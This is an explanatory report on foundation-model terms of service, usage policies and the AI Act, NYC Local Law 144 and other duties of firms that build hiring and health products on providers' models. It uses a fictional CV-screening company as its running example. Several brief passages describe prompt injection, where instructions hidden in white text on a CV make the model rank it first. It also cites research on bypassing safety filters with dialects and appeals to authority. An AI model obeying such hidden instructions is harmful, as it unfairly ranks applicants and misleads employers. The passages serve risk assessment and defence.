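# Foundation Model Terms of Service and the Safety Obligations of Downstream Deployers

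## Model providers, downstream firms and the contracts between them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to many tasks. The nearest category in EU law is the general-purpose AI model. Few companies can afford to train a foundation model. Most others use one from a *model provider*, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral that trains foundation models and offers them to others. A *downstream firm* is any business that builds a product on a provider's model or uses such a product in its work.

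Terms of service are the contracts behind this arrangement. They matter for safety because a downstream firm has its own duties to regulators, customers and the people its product affects, but the provider holds much of the knowledge and control the firm needs to meet them. The terms largely determine how much of each the firm gets.

A fictional company of 40 people sells CV-screening software to employers in the European Union and New York. The software ranks applicants for the recruiter by comparing their CVs with the vacancy. To do this, it sends the CVs through an API, an interface for requests, to a model running on the provider's computers. The company pays the provider $120,000 a year for this service and has not trained a model of its own.

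### The supply chain

The model provider, the first firm in the chain, chose the training data, tested the model before release and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The provider can replace the model, tighten its safeguards or cut off a customer's access. When a customer connects directly, the provider's computers also handle every input and output, in this case the CVs and the rankings.

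OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict what they do with customer content. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, dated 17 June 2025, bar it from training models on this content, though customers can opt in to a programme that allows training. The terms still carried that date in October 2026, according to the contract archive ConductAtlas. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI commits to using customer content only to deliver the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to other uses. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and the six clauses ConductAtlas quotes from it match the May 2025 wording, so the older text is a fair but uncertain guide to the current agreement.

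Many firms instead buy access through a cloud company, which hosts the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many makers on a service called Bedrock, and Google offers Claude, Anthropic's model, on its Vertex AI. The provider then sees less of how its model is used. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology it supplies to these two platforms gives it no access to customers' inputs or outputs there. However, Anthropic may designate some models as "Covered Models" and may keep their inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even on the cloud platforms. AWS also changed its terms on 16 June 2026 so that it may pass metadata from requests to Anthropic's models on to Anthropic, as ConductAtlas (2026) reported. Otherwise, the provider may know very little about what its model is doing inside the CV software. Changes by either the provider or the cloud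 company can now affect the software firm's product, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for the cloud platform.

The CV-screening company's engineers choose the model, write the instructions that accompany each CV, set the thresholds and decide what the recruiter sees. They can log everything that passes through their own software, but they cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. Both providers' contracts also forbid reverse engineering, so the engineers can learn about the model only from its outputs and what the provider publishes.

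The business user, here the employer, sees the CVs, the rankings and any settings that the software firm exposes. Only the employer knows how the rankings affect a hiring decision, for example whether a recruiter ever opens the CVs at the bottom of the list. It may not know which model produced the rankings. Some software firms pass this information on. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) links customers to the terms of AWS and the model makers. Bryter's *Addendum Claude* applies only while a customer has Claude switched on in Bryter's product, and it has its own rule on which document prevails in a conflict. An employer can therefore need to read contracts from three companies to learn the conditions on one piece of software.

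The last person in the chain is the job applicant, who receives an invitation or a rejection and may see no sign that software was involved. The applicant has no contract with the model provider, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly excludes third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who could claim rights under it. Any rights the applicant has must come from legislation or the general law.

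### The same firm under different names

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. It distinguishes a model from an AI *system*, which is roughly the finished product with a purpose and an interface. A *provider* develops or commissions a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A *downstream provider* integrates a model into an AI system and supplies that system. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, for example in its business.

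The CV-screening company is therefore a downstream provider, and the employers who buy its software are deployers. "Downstream firm" covers both. A firm's role depends on what it does with a particular system, so one firm can hold several roles. If the company screens its own job applicants with its software, it is also a deployer. An employer that puts its own name on the software can take over the provider's duties. These roles have large consequences here because hiring is one of the uses that make a product a *high-risk system*, to which the Act applies strict duties.

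OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts instead call the CV-screening company the "Customer" and the employers "End Users" or "Users". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application. The company is therefore responsible to OpenAI for how recruiters use its application, even though it does not employ them.

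Data protection law adds another pair of roles. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer will usually be the controller of the CVs, the software company its processor, and the model provider a processor one step further down. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) nevertheless describes the customer as the controller, though it also incorporates the standard EU clauses for transfers from one processor to another. OpenAI (2025) more explicitly covers customers that are themselves processors, at least for data from the United Kingdom. A firm's role under data protection law does not determine whether it is a provider or a deployer under the AI Act, so it cannot infer its duties for a high-risk system from being called a processor in its data contract.

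### The documents that make up the contract

An API contract consists of several documents. The main agreement incorporates the others *by reference*, so they bind the customer even though they are on separate web pages. Anthropic's main documents are the Commercial Terms, the Service Specific Terms and the Data Processing Addendum. OpenAI's are the Services Agreement, the data processing addendum (in force since 1 January 2026) and the *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026. The right-hand column shows the ranking from the May 2025 agreement.

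| Document | What it covers | Place in Anthropic's contract | Place in OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order form | Price, quantity, duration | None in the online terms; a web page sets prices | Prevails over the documents ranked below it |
| Service-specific terms | Extra rules for particular features, such as beta versions | Prevail over the main agreement | Second |
| Main agreement | Permission to use the service, promises, liability, termination | Base text | Third |
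| Usage policy | Forbidden and conditionally allowed uses | Binding, with no stated rank | Fourth |
| Data processing addendum | Personal data, security breaches, audits | Prevails over the main agreement | Binding, with no stated rank |
| Technical documentation | How to use the API | Part of the services that Anthropic supplies "as is" | Customers must follow it; OpenAI promises that its services materially conform to it |
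| System card | Tests, known risks, safeguards | Outside the contract | Absent from the ranked documents |

The ranking can change what a customer has bought. Suppose the CV-screening company has obtained a promise from Anthropic to retain no data, and has repeated that promise to employers. If its engineers then switch to a Covered Model, the Service Specific Terms override the promise, and Anthropic may keep the CVs for safety review. What the company told the employers is then no longer true, even though nobody has renegotiated anything.

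OpenAI's data processing addendum has no clause on which document prevails, and the May 2025 ranking omits the addendum. The order form's priority is also not entirely certain. The Services Agreement puts it first, but the Service terms of November 2026 prevail over the customer's "Agreement" with OpenAI, a word that could well include an order form. A customer with a special condition in its order form would have the better argument, because the Services Agreement deals with order forms by name, but it would still have to argue the point. The edition of the agreement for US government buyers, which carries a federal approval date of 30 April 2026, keeps the May 2025 ranking.

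A downstream firm looking for a model's known weaknesses would naturally turn to its system card, the document a provider publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Shorter ones are called model cards. Anthropic lists its legal documents on one page, and OpenAI lists its own in *Terms & policies*, but neither list includes system cards. Anthropic also offers to email customers when it updates any of five contract documents, and the system card is not one of them. Both main agreements end with an "entire agreement" clause, under which the contract documents replace any other understanding between the parties, so a reassuring sentence in a system card is hard to enforce as a promise.

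The boundary is less clear with OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement defines "Documentation" as any documentation OpenAI gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". Read literally, that could include a system card. The Service terms suggest a narrower meaning, because the requirement to follow the documentation refers to the technical pages for developers.

A cloud platform adds a second set of terms. Anthropic's help page *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* refers people who reach Claude through another company's platform to that platform's terms, but on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's terms apply as well. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic", and customers who use it there accept a Bedrock version of Anthropic's Commercial Terms, dated 18 August 2025, alongside AWS's own terms. For Alibaba's Qwen models,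 in the same catalogue, AWS is the seller and Alibaba's licences apply as additional terms. The company that hosts a model may therefore differ from the company that owes the customer performance, depending on the model.

### How the contract comes into being

A downstream firm can be bound by a model provider's terms without signing anything. Anthropic's Commercial Terms take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first accesses the service, whichever is earlier. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement binds a customer that clicks "I agree", accepts an order form or uses the services.

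The moment of acceptance is even easier to miss on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the first call to another company's model counts as agreement to that model's licence. AWS advises organisations that want to read the licence first to block the model in their access settings until they agree to it. If a firm deletes the agreement afterwards, its next call to the model creates it again. At a company of 40 people, the person who concludes the contract may well be an engineer trying out a model. Both providers require whoever accepts for a company to have authority to do so, so it is up to the company to make sure that its engineers do not accept terms it has never read.

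Some information does reach the model provider at this point. First-time customers must normally fill in a form before using Claude on Bedrock, giving their company name, website, industry and intended use, and stating whether their users are inside or outside the company. Anthropic can learn from the form that a customer plans to screen CVs, but in AWS's ordinary commercial regions the customer gets access immediately, before anyone judges whether the model suits the job. One of Bedrock's access routes does not require the form.

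Under both providers' terms, the law governing the contract depends on the customer's location. Irish law applies to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and Californian law applies to all others. If the CV-screening company is based in New York, Californian law governs its contract even for software it sells to employers in Berlin, though the AI Act can still apply to those sales.

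### Standard terms, negotiated agreements and open-weight licences

Everything described so far belongs to *standard terms*, which one side writes and offers to all customers without negotiation. Lawyers call such a contract a contract of adhesion. The CV-screening company has accepted such terms and cannot add its own in a purchase order, because any such additions are void under OpenAI's agreement. The provider can also change the terms on its own. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately when they respond to a change in the law. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges material, with an exception for legal compliance, and treats continued use as acceptance.

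A negotiated enterprise agreement can change any of this. Sometimes the difference shows in how the agreement is formed. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, for example, takes effect when both parties have signed it. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, even a signed order form gives some protection, because later updates generally do not apply to it. An order placed on an automated web page lacks that protection.

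OpenAI's terms for US government customers show what it will concede to a large buyer. A government customer enters the agreement by accepting an order form, not merely by using the service. Continued use still counts as acceptance of minor updates, but material changes need both parties' signatures. OpenAI has also dropped the clause requiring the customer to *indemnify* it, that is, to defend it against outsiders' claims and pay the resulting costs. The terms of most private deals are not public. When the software company ServiceNow agreed in January 2026 to build OpenAI's models into its products for three years, the two companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether a customer of that size also gets better safety information.

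Under an *open-weight licence*, by contrast, anyone who accepts the terms can download the model's weights, run them and usually modify them. If the CV-screening company ran a Qwen model on its own machines, Alibaba would receive none of the CVs and could not replace the version in use or suspend the company's access. The company would control everything that happens after the download, but it would still lack the training data and any tests that Alibaba had not published. Such licences also normally include no warranty and do not oblige the provider to help. If the company used the same model through Bedrock, it would give up some of that control because AWS would run the model, and it would have to comply with AWS's terms as well as the licence.

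## What downstream firms must do, and what they need to know

The CV-screening company's most detailed duties will come from the EU AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes software meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn the main requirements for such software into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions.

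These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For hiring software, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. The regulation also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so related duties elsewhere in the Act have no effect until those dates.

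Software placed on the EU market before the high-risk duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The model provider's decisions could therefore end the company's exemption. If the provider retires the model in 2028, the company must replace the component that ranks the applicants, and an authority could well treat that as a significant change.

### The company's duties under the AI Act

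Most of the high-risk duties fall on the CV-screening company, as the system's provider, and not on the firm that trained the model.

The company must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the company must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the software before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, such as a limit on the gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. The risk management duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

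The data governance requirements are less clear. The Act requires a firm to use suitable, representative data, know where it came from, and examine it for bias. For systems developed without techniques that involve training a model, these requirements apply only to the testing data. The company trains nothing itself, and Punzi and colleagues limit their questions about data choices and sources to testing data. Their reading is sensible but not certain, because the product depends on a model that another firm trained. If the requirements also cover training data, the company would need information about that data that its model provider may regard as a trade secret.

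Before sale, the company must also draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what this must include, such as any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the company used them, the versions of relevant software, signed test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes and changes over the product's life. Where relevant, the documentation must also include the provenance of the training data. A company of 40 people may use a simplified form, but it must still keep the documents for ten years after the software goes on the market.

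The software must log events automatically so that someone can later trace a risk or a substantial change to the system. The company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must state the software's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the software must perform consistently and resist errors and attacks. For example, an applicant might attack it by hiding an instruction in white text on a CV for the model to rank that CV first. The company must also design the software so that the recruiter can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and override it.

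The company then checks all this in a *conformity assessment*. For hiring software, the European Commission's *Article 43* provides for an internal check, so no outside examiner will point out what is missing. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, has the company examine its own quality management and technical documentation. The company also signs the declaration of conformity. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new version of the model could be such a change.

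After the sale, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the company must actively collect and analyse data on how the software performs throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. If the company has reason to think the software breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It also needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory rankings can qualify even when nobody is physically harmed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could leave the company as little as three months to use it.

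### The employer's duties under the AI Act

The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. Osborne Clarke's text requires it to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must monitor the software and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the software at work, it must inform affected workers and their representatives, and it must tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the software and inform the company and the authorities.

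An ordinary private employer does not have to do the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and some other deployers. However, a rejected applicant may ask the employer for a meaningful explanation of the software's role in the decision. The employer can explain only what the software company has told it, and the software company knows only part of how the model reached its score.

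### Duties outside the AI Act

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use AI in hiring to obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor, and each audit is valid for up to a year (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*). The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer whose recruiters give the tool's rankings little weight may fall outside it.

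For software that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The law sets no minimum ratio, but employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants before using the tool. Employers are responsible for complying, but they will expect the software company to help, and one audit can cover several employers if they contribute their own data.

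Under the amended EU AI Act, where EU device law already requires an outside body to assess a medical device, that body will also check the AI Act's requirements. A maker of diagnostic software that runs on someone else's model must therefore convince that body that its documentation is sufficient. The Commission may still remove requirements that duplicate device law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The standard requires the device maker's purchasing information to include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will announce relevant changes before making them. A standard-form contract that lets the supplier change the product at will is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

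Banks have long bought models from vendors, and their supervisors expect them to examine those models. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk has been in effect since May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Under it, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model meets the bank's own validation standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and compare the model's performance with the bank's own outcomes. These are supervisory expectations, not legislation, but a bank that ignores them will have to explain why to its supervisor.

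Negligence law applies in every sector. In common-law countries, a firm that owes someone a duty of care must take the precautions a reasonable business would against dangers it knows about or should know about. A warning in a system card can therefore count against a firm that never read it. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so a rejected applicant would usually do better under discrimination law, and the duty matters more for software that can injure people or damage property.

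### What each duty requires a firm to know

| Duty | Information needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Known weaknesses, foreseeable misuse, test results | Model provider for the model; company for the product; employer for actual use |
| Data governance | Origin, representativeness and bias of the data | Company for testing data; model provider for training data |
| Technical documentation | Components, versions, test reports, limits, changes | Company, with gaps that only the model provider can fill |
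| Logging | Inputs, outputs, times, exact model version | Company, except perhaps the exact version |
| Accuracy and robustness | Error rates by group, known attacks, effects of changes | Company for the product; model provider for the model |
| Human oversight | Limits, signs of malfunction, meaning of a score | Company and model provider |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a change affects compliance | Model provider knows of the change; company can measure its effect |
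| Monitoring and incident reports | Performance in use, complaints, failures elsewhere | Employer, company and model provider |
| Employer's duties | Instructions, limits, reasons for a ranking | Company and employer |
| Local Law 144 audit | Scores by sex, race and ethnicity | Employer and company |
| Medical-device supply | Advance notice of changes | Model provider |
| Bank's check of a vendor model | Validation evidence, data, assumptions, outcomes | Model provider for the first three; bank for outcomes |
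| Care in negligence | Dangers that a reasonable firm would discover | Model provider's warnings; firm's own tests and complaints |

The right-hand column lists the model provider in most rows. The firms need seven things that they can get only from the provider or with its cooperation.

The first is the model's *known limits*. Suppose the provider has found that its model underrates work experience described in Polish. If the company knows this, it could have Polish CVs translated, exclude them from automatic ranking or warn employers. Otherwise, it may learn of the problem from a complaint.

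*Test results* show how serious a weakness is and under what conditions it appears. A general statement that the provider tested for gender bias does not help much if the tests used English chat conversations and the company ranks German CVs. The company needs the figures and enough detail about the method to judge whether the results apply to its own use.

*Data provenance* means where the training data came from and how the provider selected it. If the data included few CVs from people with vocational qualifications, the company has a reason to test more closely how the system treats those applicants. The company also needs this information for its documentation if an authority takes the wider view of the data duty.

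*Notice of changes* must reach the company early enough for it to act. With a month's warning of a new version, its engineers can run the old and new versions on the same test CVs, decide whether the change calls for a new conformity assessment, and tell employers. If they learn of the change only afterwards, the software will already have ranked applicants in a way nobody tested.

The company can also learn from other customers' problems, so it needs *notice of incidents*. If hidden instructions in CVs have manipulated a rival's recruitment tool, the model provider may hear of it months before the CV-screening company does. The provider could pass on the method of attack without naming the customer.

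*Version records* connect a result to the model version that produced it. An applicant who was rejected in January may complain in June, after the provider has updated the model twice. If the logs show only a general model name, the company cannot reliably reproduce or explain the ranking. Facchini therefore recommends that every response identify the version that generated it.

Finally, the company needs a *right to test*, meaning permission and enough technical access to examine the model, including with hostile inputs. It can find out whether hidden text works on its software only by sending some. The company and its independent auditor both need assurance that they will not lose their accounts for doing so.

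### What the company can find out by testing

The company can learn a great deal by itself, without access to the model's weights. It can compare the rankings with experienced recruiters' judgements, run the same CV repeatedly to see whether the score changes, and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Punzi and colleagues also suggest removing one attribute at a time, such as a university, and recording how the score changes. The company knows its customers' vacancies and languages better than the model provider does, so its tests of the finished product should be more informative than the provider's general ones.

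The firm has to be careful with real applicants' data. The amended AI Act allows a firm to use sensitive data such as ethnicity for bias detection only if other data would not be enough, and only if no other party has access to it. Sending real CVs marked with ethnicity through the provider's API could break that second condition. Invented CVs avoid this problem, but they need to resemble the real ones.

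Testing also has a statistical limit. If the company checks 3,000 CVs and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because the upper end of the 95% confidence range is roughly three divided by the number of tests. At 500,000 CVs a year, that rate would produce about 500 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the test CVs are a fair sample of future ones, which they will not be if applicants start using a trick the testers did not think of.

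Testing will not reveal what was in the training data, which weaknesses the provider found before release, what it plans to change next month or what has gone wrong for its other customers. The company may notice that the scores have shifted, but without the provider's help it can only guess why. Downloading the model's weights would help with some of this, because the company could keep using the same version and inspect how the model handles a CV. Punzi and colleagues suggest evidence for checking how the software computes its score, which includes the provider's own model card for a closed model, and they add the scoring algorithm itself for an open one.

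### Whether the firm needs to know the model at all

A sceptic could say that the company is responsible for its system and doesn't need to know about the model inside it. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the whole product. An employer cares whether the rankings are accurate and fair, and the New York auditor can calculate an impact ratio without asking the model provider for anything. Manufacturers in other industries routinely buy parts without knowing how they work inside.

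This is a good argument against demanding everything, and it is strongest for data provenance. If the company's tests show that the rankings are fair for every group an employer recruits from, knowing where the training text came from adds little, except to suggest what to test next. The main remaining reason to ask for it is legal, and depends on how authorities interpret the data duty.

The argument is weaker for known limits and incidents. The company has to deal with foreseeable risks, and a weakness the provider has already found is clearly foreseeable. Lawmakers evidently did not think that testing the finished product would be enough. The Act requires the technical documentation to cover third-party models, and its security duties extend to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Under the European Union's amended text, a firm that turns another firm's ordinary AI system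 into a high-risk one is normally entitled to information on known limitations and failure modes, and to technical access for testing.

Unlike an ordinary part, a foundation model can change after a firm has built it into a product. A car maker that has tested a brake pad can expect the pad already fitted to a car to stay the same. The CV-screening company's model runs on someone else's computers, and Facchini found that a model called by the same name behaved significantly differently a year later. The company may have tested its whole system carefully and changed nothing since, but its results can still describe software that no longer exists. Even someone who cares only about the system therefore needs notice of changes and a record of versions.

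## Usage policies and the duties they place on customers

Usage policies list forbidden and conditionally allowed uses. They are part of the contract, so a firm that breaks a rule can lose access to the model. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024.

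### How the rules reach the employer

The CV-screening company is also responsible for recruiters' compliance with these rules. Anthropic permits customers and their users to use Claude only in line with its usage policy. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from letting end users break its policies, and xAI (2025) holds enterprise customers responsible for every end user. Employers have usually signed nothing with these providers, so the company needs to put the rules into its own contract with each employer. Otherwise it has promised the provider that employers will follow rules they never agreed to. Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who buy access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, as Cornelißen points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), a German guide for product teams.

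OpenAI used to review products before they launched. According to the changelog in its usage policies, developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November, when OpenAI switched to monitoring. It still requires advance approval in some cases, such as for platforms that give outsiders direct access to its models, but not merely because an application uses a model to power its features. The CV software can therefore start ranking applicants without OpenAI reviewing it first.

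Providers now enforce their usage policies mainly by monitoring use. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations and make legally required disclosures. Anthropic's Safeguards Team also monitors use, and Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend, or terminate its access.

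Providers can detect violations of some rules more easily than others. A request for help with a weapon appears in the prompt, but a recruiter's failure to read CVs before rejecting applicants leaves no trace on the provider's computers. Anthropic can ask the recruiter's company how it uses Claude, and the company must cooperate with reasonable requests. To give a convincing answer, the company would need records of what its recruiters opened and changed.

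### Hiring, health and agents

All three providers allow AI in hiring, but under different conditions. Their policies differ much more on health. The table also covers *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as emailing applicants and booking their interviews.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review; no classification of people by personal traits | Screening and ranking allowed if a qualified person reviews the result and the applicant learns that AI was used | No automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights without human supervision |
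| Health | Services "not intended" for diagnosis or treatment; advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional's involvement | Diagnosis and treatment advice allowed with qualified review and disclosure | No use of the Gemini API in clinical practice, for medical advice or in regulated devices |
| Agents | User provides oversight suited to the task and its consequences | Customer ensures that agents' actions comply with the policy | Customer is solely responsible and must not automatically bypass requests for human confirmation |

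The hiring rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are the most specific. They cover "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". Before anyone acts on a ranking, a person with the training or experience to evaluate it and the authority to change it must review it meaningfully, and that person remains responsible for the decision. Someone must also tell the applicant clearly that AI was involved, but need not name the model. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but hiring is not on that list, so even an automatic invitation to interview needs a reviewer.

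Some of the company's features may fall outside these requirements. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the recommendation, and fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. These exemptions could cover summarising a CV for a recruiter or removing applicants who lack a driving licence that the job requires, but they clearly do not cover ranking applicants.

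A company that relied on Anthropic's previous announcement could easily miss this. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs, "not for business to business interactions". The CV-screening company sells to businesses, and recruiters see its output, so it could fairly argue then that the requirements did not apply. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a listed recommendation, with no exemption for business customers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) nevertheless presents the changes to the high-risk requirements as clarification.

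An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in employment, with no exception for human supervision. The current version has that exception, yet Google similarly reassured customers in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Google may always have read its ban as allowing supervised decisions, but a customer could not have known this from the old text. Customers are safer comparing the two versions and disregarding the announcement.

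OpenAI has broadened its rule on human review. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* required review of high-stakes "decisions", while the current version refers to "actions", which include decisions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. Placing an applicant 400th on a list might count as such a step even if nobody calls it a decision. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review or how thorough it must be. Its separate ban on classifying people by personal traits could also affect the software if it infers conscientiousness from an applicant's writing style, though checking a CV for a forklift certificate looks safe.

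In health, the choice of provider can determine whether a product is allowed at all. Google's API terms, effective 23 March 2026, still exclude clinical practice, medical advice and any use that a medical device regulator oversees or must approve. A company that makes diagnostic software cannot satisfy these terms by involving a doctor. It may be able to use a Gemini model through Google Cloud, but it would have to check the conditions of that separate contract. Google also publishes models for health developers, and its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* lists automated healthcare decisions as a prohibited use.

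OpenAI's position is less clear. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it also makes customers responsible for following the law in "any use" in a medical context. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians who use that product must verify its information and must not rely on it primarily or solely in decisions about a patient. They may not use it to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. Anthropic allows diagnosis and treatment recommendations if a qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, reviews them first and the patient knows that AI was involved.

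### Whether providers can enforce their rules

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and identified 127 distinct restrictions on uses that the policies explicitly prohibited. As of April 2024, Anthropic's policy had 69 of these restrictions, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Only eight of the 30 policies restricted medical advice. The counts are a weak measure of strictness, because all 30 developers also banned unlawful content in general terms.

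The most common restrictions in Klyman's sample concerned content, such as disinformation and harassment. The 2026 policies devote more space to what a model does. Anthropic now sets conditions for software that ranks job applicants and for machines that could injure someone, and OpenAI's rule on high-stakes uses extends to transactions and submissions. The differences between providers that worried Klyman remain. For example, if the CV-screening company switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's usage policy will require it to tell applicants about the AI, which OpenAI's policy did not.

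Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Somewhat more information is now available, including a threat intelligence report that Anthropic published in September 2026. But Anthropic cites the report for patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. These cases are little help to a recruitment company trying to work out how much a reviewer must read for a review to be "meaningful".

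Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. A copyright licence can impose conditions because the owner has the right to stop unlicensed copying. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely does not protect model weights and outputs, so there may be nothing to license. A provider could sue for breach of contract instead, but in the United States federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would create much the same right as copyright. They note that providers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction over breaches. They think legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

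A provider that hosts its own model rarely needs a court to enforce its usage policy, because it can refuse the customer's next request. This power does not depend on copyright, and a company whose product needs the model will normally comply long before a judge hears the case. Klyman adds that businesses, wanting to avoid legal risk, will probably comply even with policies for downloadable models, whose use developers can hardly monitor.

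This reply is convincing when the customer is an identifiable company with a product to protect. It is weaker for anonymous users, who can open another account, and for anyone running downloaded weights. Klyman cites research in which unusual dialects and appeals to authority got past the safety filters even on hosted models. A provider also cannot suspend a customer for a breach it never detects. The human-review rule for hiring is therefore enforceable in principle, but depends mostly on the company and the employers choosing to follow it.

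When customers use Anthropic's models through a cloud platform, Anthropic normally sees no inputs or outputs, so the platform has to do much of the monitoring. In 2024, Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built the tools to enforce each developer's separate policy.

### Duties to evaluate, warn and oversee

Besides banning certain uses, providers assign customers positive duties. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs are appropriate for its use case, including where they need human review. Under the 2025 text of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, customers were to lower the safety settings only if this was necessary and appropriate. Since March 2026, they have also been responsible for working out which safety settings and "factuality tools" their use requires, so a customer can now be at fault for leaving an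 unsuitable default in place.

The CV-screening company is well suited to this job because it knows its customers' vacancies, but it can evaluate only what it can test or read about. None of these clauses obliges the provider to share its own test results, such as the error rate on German CVs.

Anthropic also requires the customer to warn its users that factual statements in outputs may be false, incomplete or out of date and should be checked independently. For the CV software, those users are the employers and their recruiters. The warning is useful for a statement such as "this applicant has no teaching qualification", which a recruiter can check against the CV. It is much less useful for a score of 62 out of 100, because there is no single fact to look up. A general warning would also not meet the AI Act's requirement that the instructions for use state how accurate the software is.

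Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 places heavier duties on users of agents. The user decides what access, authority and instructions an agent receives, and is responsible for what it does and shares. The user must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and communications, and oversee it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. For purchases, this includes monitoring accounts and promptly reporting errors to the bank or payment provider.

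The section applies to OpenAI's "dots and related agentic features", so it may not cover an agent that the CV-screening company builds itself through the API. The company would still be responsible for that agent, because it is responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic explicitly includes agents that customers build and the actions those agents take through browsers and connected systems.

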